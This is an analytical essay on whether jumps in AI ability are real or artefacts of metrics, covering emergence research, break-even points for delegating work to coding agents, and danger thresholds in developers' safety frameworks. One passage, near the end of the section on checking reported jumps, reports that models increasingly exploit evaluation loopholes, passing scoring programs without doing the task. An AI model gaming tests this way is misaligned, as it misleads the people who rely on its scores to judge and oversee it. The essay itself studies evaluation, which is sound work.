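"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines results from BIG-Bench, where researchers had used 39 preferred metrics. Claimed emergent abilities appeared under only four of these, and more than 92% of them appeared under just two, exact match and multiple choice. When the paper rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score on tasks where multiple choice had shown emergence, the jumps disappeared. It also produced jumps deliberately by changing how image classifiers were tested. These networks improve smoothly as they grow, but if the test requires several images in a row to be right, they seem to acquire the ability abruptly.

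The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench used those two metrics. If they accounted for 90% of all results, finding 92% of the jumps there would be unsurprising. The LaMDA result is better evidence because it keeps the model and task the same and changes only the scoring.

GPT-3's published scores allow a rough check of the argument. If every product of two-digit numbers had four digits, and the model got each digit right independently, the multiplication scores in the earlier table would imply per-digit accuracies of 41%, 41%, 45%, 50%, 52% and 74%. The last rise is still the largest, but it covers a 13-fold increase in size. For each doubling in size, it is about twice as steep as the rise from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, compared with nearly five times as steep in the raw scores. All-or-nothing scoring could therefore explain much of this jump.

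The jump in addition is harder to attribute to the scoring method. If every sum had three digits, the accuracy per digit would be 34%, 36%, 45%, 49%, 82% and 100%. Accuracy still rises 33 points between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, about a doubling in size. This calculation is rough because it treats digits as independent, when one missed carry can spoil the next column. But it suggests that the larger model had learned something about adding that the smaller one lacked. Schaeffer and colleagues could not have seen a jump at that point in their own graphs, because they had access to only four sizes of GPT-3, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. A jump inside a gap that wide can look like a steady slope.

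Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the critique. In an appendix, they examined six BIG-Bench tasks and found that the loss on the right answers fell even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They acknowledged that the usual scores had hidden this progress, but thought this didn't explain why the scores rose sharply or how to predict the size at which they would. On the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss began to fall faster at about the size where the score rose sharply.

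On the other three tasks, which were multiple choice, the loss fell for the wrong options as well as for the right one. Wei and colleagues think this happened because larger models give less extreme probabilities. Whatever the cause, a smooth fall in loss on the right answer doesn't prove that a model was gradually learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

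Some jumps remain even with a smoother metric, according to *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which suggests that scoring doesn't cause all of them. The paper compares models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. When the text, tokens and network design were the same, models with the same loss performed equally well on a range of tasks, whether they were large models with less training or small models with more. On some of the tasks, an ability appeared only once the loss fell below a particular value, under both continuous and discontinuous metrics.

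The older results fit this account. In Wei and colleagues' list, performance on MMLU rose sharply at 280 billion parameters in Google DeepMind's Gopher models and at 70 billion in its Chinchilla models. The largest models in the two families were trained with about the same amount of computing power. A fixed threshold in size can't explain both figures, but a threshold in loss could, because a smaller model trained on more text can reach a similar loss.

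Du and colleagues' finding combines the two views. The loss falls along a predictable curve, and an ability appears when the loss reaches a certain threshold. A developer who knew the threshold could estimate which future model would have the ability. But nobody can find the threshold by extrapolating from models that haven't reached it, and Du and colleagues redefine emergence on this basis.

Loss thresholds are also less useful for judging today's releases than they would have been in 2022. They apply only to models that share training text, tokenization and design, and models from different companies don't. Post-training can change what a model does without lowering its pretraining loss, so two models on the same side of a loss threshold may differ a great deal.

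*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a different reason to expect real thresholds. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, process text through a stack of layers. The paper describes a retrieval problem that takes a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. A transformer with fewer layers can't do the whole task, whichever metric researchers use to score it.

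This is a good argument that emergence can be real, but it uses a problem built for the purpose and concerns what a network can do in a single pass. A model that writes down intermediate results can use its layers again for each new token, and the eight-digit additions suggest how much this can reduce the model size a task requires.

### Sudden learning inside a training run

A jump can also happen while a single model trains. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 study in which Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after training on about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

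The models got better at using the earlier part of a text to predict the rest. The study measured the benefit of having the earlier text in nats, the unit of the loss. Before the change, the benefit was less than 0.15 nats, and afterwards it was about 0.4 in models of all sizes. A benefit of 0.15 nats typically makes the right token 16% more likely, and 0.4 nats makes it 49% more likely.

According to Kendiukhov, the change coincides precisely with the formation of a mechanism called an induction head. Suppose a story introduces a character as Ada Okafor and later mentions Ada again. One part of the network, in an early layer, attaches a record of the previous word to each word, so "Okafor" carries a record of "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, a second part, in a later layer, finds the word with that record and raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next. The second part can't work until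 the first one does, and a model with one layer has no later layer for it. This may be why the improvement comes quickly once both parts work.

The metric critique doesn't easily account for this change, because the loss reflects every small improvement. But the jump occurs within one model's training, not between two finished models. All the models with enough layers had made the change by about 5 billion tokens. Developers train frontier models on far more text, so a comparison of finished models would probably miss it. Induction heads are good evidence that networks can learn abruptly, but much weaker evidence that customers will see a leap between releases.

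In grokking, a network learns a rule long after it has memorised the examples. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, summarise its discovery by Power and colleagues, who trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The networks soon got almost all their training examples right but were still guessing on sums they hadn't seen. After much more training, they suddenly got the unseen sums right too. Someone who had stopped the training early would have concluded that the networks could only memorise.

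Hong and Hong also claim to have found an abrupt change in their own 3.6-million-parameter language model as it went from producing fragments to producing whole words. The change showed up in their statistics on vocabulary and word length but not in the ordinary loss curves. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one tiny model and because Schaeffer and colleagues taught people to distrust jumps that appear only on specially chosen measures.

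### Many sudden gains in a smooth average

If networks learn some things abruptly, the smoothness of the scaling laws needs an explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss one from Michaud and others (2023), who propose that predicting language consists of many separate skills, or "quanta", and that larger networks can learn more of them.

Suppose a network can learn 100 skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and each of which decides 1% of its predictions. When it learns the 71st skill, its overall accuracy rises from 70% to 71%, and the developer sees another small step on a smooth curve. The score on a test of that skill alone goes from 0% to 100%. A task that needs the 12th, 40th and 71st skills together also becomes possible then, even though the network learned the first two long before.

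A broad index such as the ECI can also miss a jump because one skill could appear overnight and move the index by only a fraction of a point.

Schaeffer and colleagues called the proposal a very interesting hypothesis but thought it was an open question whether language divides up this way. If it doesn't, smooth averages may come from smooth learning.

Chance may also affect when an ability appears. Training starts from random values, which are set by a random seed. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites a study in which changing one parameter by about a ten-billionth could alter the result as much as starting again with new random values. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, mentions bimodal seed distributions, in which training runs that differ only in their seed perform either well or badly, with few in between.

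Chance differences between training runs could make a steady rise in ability look like a threshold. Suppose an ability appears in 10% of training runs at one billion parameters, 30% at two billion, 70% at four billion and 95% at eight billion. A developer who trains one model of each size sees only whether each model has the ability. In 42% of cases, the ability will seem to arrive at four billion parameters and stay. It will seem to arrive at two billion and stay in another 18%, and to arrive at eight billion in another 18%.

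A developer might report a sharp threshold at one model size, and a competitor who repeated the work might find it at another. Training many models of each size would show that the probability of having the ability rises smoothly with size, although each model would still either have it or lack it. Training that many frontier models is too expensive to be realistic.

### Where the argument stands

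The best-known version of the critique is stronger than the evidence for it. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, an AI institute at his university, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." He and his co-authors are more careful in the paper, where they write that some previously claimed abilities appear to be mirages but that they are not claiming language models can't have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

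The 2025 survey finds that some jumps smooth out under a different metric and others persist. Kendiukhov's review also cites studies in which sharp jumps remained under continuous metrics. A jump reported on an exact-match or multiple-choice test is therefore suspect until someone has rescored the results with a different metric, but some jumps may remain after rescoring.

Havlík thinks this debate misses what emergence is. In his view, an ability, such as recognising cats, is emergent if it belongs to the network as a whole and no one can derive it from the behaviour of single neurons. This may well be true, but it would make nearly everything a model can do emergent, including abilities that improved by a point a year, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether a new release is an increment or a crossing.

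Newer models have also made the debate harder to settle. Wei and colleagues could compare models that differed mainly in size, but recent models also differ in their post-training and in how much computing they do before answering. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from this extra computing on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. A jump on such problems may be real but not emergent in the 2022 sense, because it came from a new method rather than more scale.

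Bengio and colleagues call models' abilities "jagged", meaning uneven. This is roughly what one would expect if models acquire many skills at different times, though uneven training data could produce the same pattern. Bengio and colleagues also consider it plausible that progress until 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

### Checking a reported jump

The most informative check is usually to switch to a metric that gives partial credit. Even if a test counts only finished tasks, the developer may have recorded how many steps each model completed or how close its answers were. If the jump disappears when each step earns credit, the skill was probably growing all along, and earlier models could have given some warning of it. The all-or-nothing score may still be the one that matters to somebody who wants to hand over the whole task, but it is a poor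 measure of how abruptly the model improved.

It is best to choose the alternative metric before looking at the results. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench offered at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics for each and about ten families of models. That makes about 88,000 combinations, so many that a few will show a jump by chance. With the same choice of metrics, a sceptic could search for one that makes a jump disappear.

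Adding intermediate models shows where a rise took place. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 shows that most of the improvement in addition came within one doubling of size. Without that version, the score would go from 11.9% to 100% over a 26-fold increase in size, which could be either a sudden jump or a steady climb. Outsiders can't make a developer train more models, but they can often test the smaller versions it sells, or rivals' models released between its main versions.

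Enlarging the test set matters most when the earlier scores were at or near zero. A model that solves one problem in 200 on average has a 61% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 problems. On a test of 1,000, that chance falls below 1%. As a rule of thumb, a model that gets none of *n* problems right may have a true success rate of up to about 3/*n*. A model that scores zero on 100 problems could therefore be completely unable to solve them or could have a success rate of 3%, so the next model's 10% may be a smaller jump in skill than it looks.

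None of these checks would catch a model that has learned to cheat. Bengio and colleagues write that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that satisfies the scoring program without doing the task could produce a sharp jump that also appears on a larger test and perhaps under a different metric. To rule this out, someone has to read what the model did.

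An outsider can draw only some conclusions from the Terminal-Bench Science scores in the first section. With only 70 tasks, the margin of error on Claude Fable 5.1's 53% and GPT-6 Astra's 65% is about 11 or 12 points either way, so their order is uncertain. But the gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 22%, is probably too wide to be due to chance.

If each task had ten steps and earned credit only if all ten were right, GPT-5.6 Sol's score would correspond to an accuracy of about 86% per step, and Fable 5.1's to about 94%. The 31-point gain would then come from cutting mistakes from 14 in every 100 steps to 6. That is a large improvement, but it would not require a skill that the earlier model lacked altogether. Only scores for the separate steps could show whether the later model had gained such a skill.

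## Finding the point at which steady progress changes what people do

A model's steady improvement can change how people work even when neither the skill nor the score jumps. Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in a December 2025 essay that steady progress leads to sudden equivalence with a rival. A machine can improve at the same pace for decades while losing nearly every time, then overtake its rival within a few years.

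### Horses and new employees

In Jones's account, steam engines arrived in 1700 and engines got about 20% better each decade for the next 200 years. For the first 120 years this made no difference to horses. Between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. *step changes from steady progress*, jzhao's short note on Jones's cases, suggests the fall was so steep because people wanted horses only for pulling things. Once engines did that more cheaply, nobody had another reason to keep 25 million horses.

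The quiet period ends in 1820, though, and the collapse begins in 1930. If engines kept improving at 20% a decade, they became more than seven times better in those 110 years and only 44% better during the collapse. That 44% alone is unlikely to explain the loss of so many horses. Other people's adoption, which the diffusion model described earlier includes, probably sped up the collapse, because a tractor is worth more in a country that already has fuel stations and mechanics.

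Jones also describes his own job, part of which was answering new colleagues' questions. One December, language models began to answer some of them. Six months later, he was getting 80% fewer questions. This is his weakest case, because it covers only one person's questions and includes no measure of how much the models improved over those six months. Habit may also have exaggerated the change, because a new employee who gets a few good answers from a model may then ask it first every time.

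### Checking the chess numbers

Jones's chess example is easier to check. He says chess programs gained 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%.

Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

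The expected score counts a win as one point and a draw as half. Ten years at 50 Elo points a year is 500 Elo points. If the grandmaster starts 250 Elo points ahead and ends 250 behind, their expected score falls from 81% to 19%. A fall from 90% to 10% needs about 763 Elo points, or a little over 15 years. A grandmaster who started at 90% would still expect to score 34% after ten years. Jones therefore overstates the speed, although going from 81% to 19% in a decade is still a reversal.

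His starting date is also hard to reconcile with the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world champion, Garry Kasparov. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) cautions that winning the match doesn't mean Deep Blue had the higher rating overall. It dates the crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902 and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. But AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* says that programs became superhuman in 1997. Even in chess, where everyone agrees on the rules and the score, the date of the crossing can differ by nine years depending on whether it is based on one famous match or a rating list.

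The rating data show none of the suddenness that Jones describes. AI Impacts estimates that the first complete chess program, in 1957, had a beginner's rating of about 800 points, though it has little confidence in its sources for that figure. Rybka's rating 49 years later was 2,102 points higher, an average gain of 43 points a year. By 2020 the best program had reached 3,558, an average gain of 47 points a year since Rybka. The largest departure from the trend between 1984 and 2018 was a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the usual rate. It came when the Swedish association that compiles the ratings introduced faster computers at about the same time as a new version of Rybka appeared.

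The next table shows when three human players would have noticed the programs improving, according to the Elo formula, if ratings had risen in a straight line from 800 points in 1957 to 2902 in 2006. The dates are approximate, partly because the Swedish association rates programs by their games against each other.

| Human player | Rating | Expected score falls to 90% | Falls to 50% | Falls to 10% |
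|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average player | 1500 | 1964 | 1973 | 1982 |
| Professional | 2200 | 1981 | 1990 | 1999 |
| Kasparov | 2851 | 1996 | 2005 | 2014 |

Each player goes from winning comfortably to losing badly in about 18 years, although the programs' progress never speeds up. Jones describes a single row of the table. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, looked at the whole table and emphasised that programs had spent about four decades beating better and better players. She found something similar in Go, while backgammon took about two decades. An employer who asks whether AI can do "what people do" is asking Grace's question, and the answer will change slowly, whereas a worker who asks whether AI can do her job is asking about a single row, as Jones does.

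Grace expected general AI to take some time to get from the least skilled work to AI research, but she gave reasons why it might progress faster than chess programs did. Doubling the hardware made chess programs only 30 to 60 points stronger, while she very roughly estimated that doubling the size of a human brain would add 300 points. She left open whether AI would scale like a chess program or like a brain.

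The idea of a fixed rival leaves out that chess players improve too, partly by learning from the machines. Magnus Carlsen's record rating of 2882, set in 2014, is 31 points above Kasparov's best, but the programs improve by that much in less than a year. It also leaves out that people still play chess against each other because they want the contest, which they didn't want from horses.

### When handing over a task starts to pay

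At work, the alternative to an AI agent is usually a person doing the task by hand. Suppose a task takes a programmer 60 minutes. If she uses an agent instead, she spends 20 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, plus another 80 on repairs if the agent fails. At a success rate of *p*, the task takes her 20 + 80(1 − *p*) minutes on average, which equals 60 when *p* is 50%. If the success rate rises from 45% to 55%, her average time falls from 64 minutes to 56, and it becomes sensible for her to use the agent.

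The ten points may not take long to gain. On the two-to-four-hour tasks in the internal OpenAI set described earlier, agents gained ten points about every three months.

The break-even point also moves when anything else about the work changes:

| Arrangement | Instructing and checking | Cost of a failure | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 20 minutes | 80 minutes | 50% |
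| Automatic tests do some of the checking | 12 minutes | 80 minutes | 40% |
| She discards failed work and does the task by hand | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 33% |
| The code is sensitive and needs a careful review | 35 minutes | 80 minutes | 69% |

A better testing tool can therefore make delegation worthwhile with last year's model.

The benefit grows gradually, even though the decision changes all at once. At a 55% success rate, the programmer saves four minutes on an hour's work, which she will hardly notice. At 90% she saves 32. She will also struggle to tell when the success rate has passed the break-even point. After 20 tasks, the margin of error on her estimate is about 22 percentage points either way, and even after 100 tasks it is about ten. For most people, the success rate will pass break-even some time before they have good evidence that it has.

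Mollick works through a similar calculation, which he calls the Equation of Agentic Work, in *Management as AI superpower*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing. 4o4 AI's *management as ai superpower* summarises his example, in which tasks took experts seven hours on average. AI finished them in minutes, but an expert needed an hour to evaluate the result. GPT-5.2 models tied with or beat the experts 72% of the time, and Mollick calculated that a worker who tried the AI on every such task would save about three hours on average. His figure works out if prompting and evaluating take two hours in all, which would put the break-even success rate at 29%. That is close to the 33% for a programmer who discards failed work, because both do the task by hand when the AI fails. Long tasks can be worth delegating to quite unreliable models if failures are easy to spot and leave nothing to repair.

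*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested models on professional work from 44 occupations and found that performance was improving roughly linearly. When progress is steady, how abruptly people change their habits depends on how much their break-even points (the success rates at which agents become worth using) differ. Suppose agents' success rates rise steadily from 45% to 60% in a year. If programmers' break-even points range evenly from 20% to 80%, the share who should use agents rises from 42% to 67%. If they all lie between 45% and 60%, the share rises from 0% to 100%. So a whole profession may change suddenly just because its members do similar work, even if AI is improving steadily.

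### Tasks that need a dependable answer

Some tasks gain nothing from better models for a long time. In *Are better models better?* (January 2025), the technology analyst Evans asked ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, how many elevator operators the United States had in 1980. The census figure is 21,982. ChatGPT got it wrong when he simply asked, when he pointed it to the source, and even when he gave it the document and told it where to look.

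Evans was more bothered that he couldn't recognise a right answer without doing all the work himself. Suppose he can look up a figure in ten minutes or ask a model for it in one. If he can only check the answer by looking it up, asking wastes a minute whether the model is right 60% of the time or 95%. If he skips the check, and each wrong figure leads to 15 hours of corrections later, asking saves time on average only when the model is right more than 99% of the time. An improvement from 60% to 98% would therefore be useless to him, even if it looked impressive on a benchmark.

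Newer models may well find the number of elevator operators, but Evans's distinction still explains why some occupations change before others. He thought generative AI had caught on first in software development and marketing because people in those fields can usually see or test for mistakes. He didn't know whether models would ever become dependable enough for other work, though he allowed that they might eventually be right 99.99% of the time.

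He noticed another way to reach that point. Anthropic's Claude refused to answer his question because it would probably make something up. A model that reliably flags its doubtful answers could let users trust the others, even if it got no better at answering.

### Thresholds nobody has measured

Mollick had made a more optimistic argument in mid-2024, in *Gradually, then Suddenly* on One Useful Thing. Digital cameras sold to a small market until their resolution roughly matched a typical Polaroid's, and then took over within a couple of years. He expected AI to cross many such thresholds as it steadily improved, with only a few people noticing each one.

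One of his examples came from working on the article, when he wanted the data from a chart in an old PDF. GPT-4 had produced nonsense when he tried similar tasks earlier that year, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were basically flawless, and he decided to use AI for this work from then on. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4o scores only three points higher than the original GPT-4. A few charts are a small test, but they show how a modest gain on a broad index can coincide with a change in what someone does by hand.

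In another of Mollick's examples, a better interface was enough to change what he did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came with artifacts, small programs that it writes and runs beside the conversation. GPT-4 had offered a more powerful version of this for over a year, but Claude's was faster and easier to use. Mollick used it to turn a company's accounts into an interactive dashboard, then asked for simulations of the company's future.

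Camera makers could count pixels, but Mollick admits that thresholds in AI are often a matter of "experience and vibes". He suggests keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can't quite do yet and trying them again on every new model, so that the user sets the threshold before the model arrives. The list works best for a single yes-or-no task, such as reading the chart. To tell whether a model's success rate on routine work has risen from 45% to 55%, a user has to count successes over many tasks.

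### The coding agents of November 2025

Programmers' accounts of late 2025 are among the clearest reports of AI crossing a threshold in everyday work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), published on 24 November, called the new model the best in the world for coding and a preview of larger changes to how work gets done. OpenAI released its GPT-5.1 models that month. Both companies also sold coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which use a model to edit files and run programs on the user's computer.

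In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) says the agents went from "often-work to mostly-work". Before November, he had to correct Claude Code so often that it didn't clearly save him time. Afterwards, he could use it every day without spending most of that time fixing its mistakes. By the programmer's calculation in the previous example, Willison had passed the break-even point.

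Others agreed. Willison's collection of posts includes one from February 2026 by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, who wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Paul Ford, a writer who once ran a software firm, was finishing side projects he had put aside for a decade or more. Max Woolf, a sceptic about coding agents, came to think that Opus 4.5 and its successors were ten times better than models released only months earlier.

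The benchmarks showed a much smaller change. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 77.2% in September. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, gives Opus 4.5's score as 80.9%, which means about a sixth fewer failures. Small cuts in the rate of mistakes add up over a long task, so the programmers could still be right, but nobody would have predicted their reaction from these scores. METR's results were also mixed, with Opus 4.5 setting a record time horizon at 50% success but not at 80%.

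### Hindsight, holidays and better tools

Willison himself didn't notice a crossing when it happened. Willison (2025), *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, written on the day of the release, describes two days of work with a preview. Opus 4.5 did most of a large revision to one of his programs, touching 39 files. When the preview expired with some of the work unfinished, he went back to Sonnet 4.5 and carried on at the same pace. He thought the new model was excellent, but he couldn't say with confidence that his tasks had revealed a meaningful difference between the two.

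By 4 January Willison (2026) had changed his mind. He wrote that models sometimes get incrementally better "in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", and that this had just happened. He credited Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In November 2026 he still credited Opus 4.5, but alongside the GPT-5.1 models rather than GPT-5.2. People tend to simplify events like this in memory and give them one date. He may still be right, because two days of work is far too little to detect a moderate change in reliability, and a few weeks of daily use is better evidence.

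The dates also vary from one programmer to another. Peter Steinberger, who started the AI assistant OpenClaw, was one of the heaviest users of these tools. In *Shipping at Inference-Speed*, he says that the "real unlock" for him was GPT-5, which came out in August, and that he needed a few weeks to see it. One would expect dates spread over several months if ability improves steadily and people have different break-even points, whereas a single large jump in ability should have produced more agreement.

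Free time probably affected the dates too. Willison says he and many others spent the December holidays trying out the new tools, which may be why Karpathy chose December. Some of that excitement didn't last. Willison wrote a version of the JavaScript language in Python that he later called buggy, slow and insecure, and he quietly retired several other holiday projects. But the holidays can't explain why use kept growing. By Anthropic's count, the share of projects with coding agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

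The tools are harder to separate from the models. Steinberger says he came to trust GPT-5 slowly, partly because Codex took a while to catch up with Claude Code's features. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to summarise its earlier work when its context window fills up, so that it can continue with a long task. According to Willison, OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of 2025 using reinforcement learning to improve their models' code, especially when the models worked inside Codex and Claude Code. If a company develops a model and its tool together, it may not be clear which of them improved. Users deciding whether to delegate work only need to judge how well the two perform together.

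Speed is also part of the combination, but judging by speed alone would have led Steinberger to choose the wrong agent. He found that Codex sometimes took four times as long as Claude on comparable tasks, partly because it read files for ten or fifteen minutes before writing anything. He often finished sooner with Codex anyway because he didn't have to correct its work.

Anthropic's usage data give the best evidence against a sudden step. The company measured how long Claude Code works before handing control back to the user. The longest one in a thousand of these turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and the increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic used a seven-day average, which would blur a step over a week but not over three months. The median turn, however, stayed at around 45 seconds, according to an Anthropic finding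 quoted by Latent Space, a publication on AI engineering.

These figures measure how long the agent worked, so they would stay the same if an agent went from failing to succeeding on the same 45-second job. But they suggest that people extended their trust gradually.

These programmers are also an unusual group. Willison collects their posts under a label that names November 2025 as an inflection point, so a programmer who saw no change is unlikely to appear there. Most are experienced, choose their own projects and can recognise bad code. Their break-even points are probably lower than those of a beginner, who can't check the work as quickly, or of someone maintaining a bank's payment system, where a failure does far more damage.

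The most likely account combines several of these causes. Models and tools improved together at roughly their usual pace and reached the break-even point for many experienced programmers within a few months of each other. Those programmers had time to discover this over the holidays, and people later dated the change to November. Because the programmers did change how they worked, the episode is strong evidence that they crossed a threshold, but it is weak evidence that ability jumped.

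### Willison's later inflection points

*Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026), written on the first anniversary of Opus 4.5, adds two crossings to the November one. The second came in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Willison calls a model "Fable class" if it will solve a problem by brute force once a user gives it a goal and the necessary tools. When he asked Fable 5 to fix a display fault in a web browser, it built its own way of taking screenshots and set up a small server to record what was happening. He now puts Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in the same class.

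Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, also singled out these two models, and Zvi quotes him as saying that Fable 5 was the biggest step he had felt since Opus 4.5. Cherny said that nothing in Claude Code's instructions told Fable to debug so methodically, which suggests that the improvement came from the model rather than the tool. But Cherny works for Anthropic, and Zvi judged Fable's lead on benchmarks substantial but not earth-shattering.

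The third crossing, in September and October, was in 3D modelling and games, where Willison had something close to an impossibility list. In August he asked Fable 5 for a game about a raccoon heist. The result looked like a game but played very badly. GPT-5.6 Sol did better, though its game became dull after 90 seconds. In September he told an audience that only people could design a fun game. Then he told Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, to make one of his games "a LOT more fun". It spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing the game, and he found the result deeply entertaining.

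This is better evidence than he had for November, because he had said publicly what models couldn't do before one of them did it. But it still depends on one person's judgment of what is fun. The comparison also isn't quite fair to the earlier models, since they made different games and he doesn't describe giving them 12 hours to improve their work.

Willison can't decide whether Claude Fable 5.2 is another inflection point or "just another incremental improvement". He has been getting through problems he had put off for years, and has made eight releases of his two main projects in three weeks. The model's taste also seems to match his own. If it is an inflection point, he thinks it's because Fable can now build any software he can imagine and clearly describe.

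Willison's output alone doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 crossed a threshold for him. He might be working faster because the model improved, because a year of practice has taught him to describe software well, or because one success encouraged him to try the next problem. A direct check would be to give Fable 5.1 some of the same problems, with the same descriptions and tools. If it solved nearly as many, Fable 5.2 would be an incremental improvement that arrived when he was ready to use it. If it failed at most of them, or its attempts needed so much repair that working by hand would have been quicker, Fable 5.2 would have crossed a threshold for him, even if its benchmark gains were small.

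## Deciding whether a danger threshold has been reached

A developer who wrongly decides that a model is no use to attackers may not find out until somebody has used it in an attack, whereas a programmer who trusts an agent too early loses some time and can go back to working by hand. Several developers have therefore published safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. Ability may grow gradually, but the developer still has to decide whether each model has reached a threshold.

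### From expected harm to a decision

Every danger threshold depends on a judgement about how much harm is too much. California's law on frontier AI, SB-53, counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the harm from each kind of misuse by multiplying three numbers:

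expected harm per year = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt some kind of fraud 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million. A developer with a threshold of $200 million in added harm could release it. But if letting anyone download and alter the model doubled the added harm to $250 million, the model would exceed the threshold.

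Google DeepMind's cyber threshold works roughly this way, while OpenAI's thresholds depend on what the model can do. This table paraphrases the companies' texts, which Anterola and colleagues quote.

| Company and date of text | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | Removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
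| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from only a high-level goal |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None |

A model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic's earlier policy mentioned cyberattacks but said the exact threshold and the safeguards it would require were unclear. The February 2026 version dropped the category without clarifying either.

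Developers can't count real attacks involving a model before they release it, so they use tests as a substitute. A model that fails an easy version of a dangerous task almost certainly can't do the hard version. A pass tells developers much less, because the model may still be unable to do the real task. As models improve and pass more of the easy tests, developers can no longer use those results to rule out danger. They can also miss an ability if they give the model poor tools or too little computing time. They therefore have reason to set the threshold for action below the dangerous level, which also leaves time to prepare safeguards.

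Some doubt will remain about whether a model has crossed the threshold, and adding needless safeguards costs a different amount from missing a crossing. If needless safeguards would cost a company $20 million and a missed crossing would cost society $1 billion, safeguards that prevent all the harm are worth adding whenever the chance of a crossing is above 2%. If they would prevent only half the harm, the chance must be above 4%. This is the reasoning behind treating a model as dangerous when the company merely "cannot rule out" that it is. The reasoning works only if the safeguards are cheap compared with the harm, and a company that counts only its own losses will require a higher chance of a crossing before adding them.

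In the final step, the developer applies the safeguards required for the threshold the model has reached. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, because someone could steal it or it could do damage inside the company.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. A later version finished in six of ten.

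This is a crossing if we count finished attacks, because no model had finished one before, but the change in reliability per step looks less abrupt. If each step depends on the one before and all are equally hard, completing 16 steps on average implies that Opus 4.6 succeeded at about 95% of the steps it tried. Finishing three attempts in ten implies a per-step success rate of about 96%, and finishing six in ten implies about 98%.

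However, a model with 95% reliability on each step should also have finished about one attempt in five. Opus 4.6 never finished, so some steps are probably much harder than others, and Mythos Preview got past at least one that had stopped its predecessors. This could mean it gained a skill they lacked, but confirming that would require the step-by-step records. The improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview is uncertain because each made only ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% with three successes and about 26% to 88% with six.

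Mythos Preview looked less unusual on broad measures. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus cited a graph by Naam and wrote that the model was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI. He also objected that its 50% time horizon doesn't show much about its reliability. But low reliability gives a defender little protection, because an attacker who fails seven times out of ten may be able to try again.

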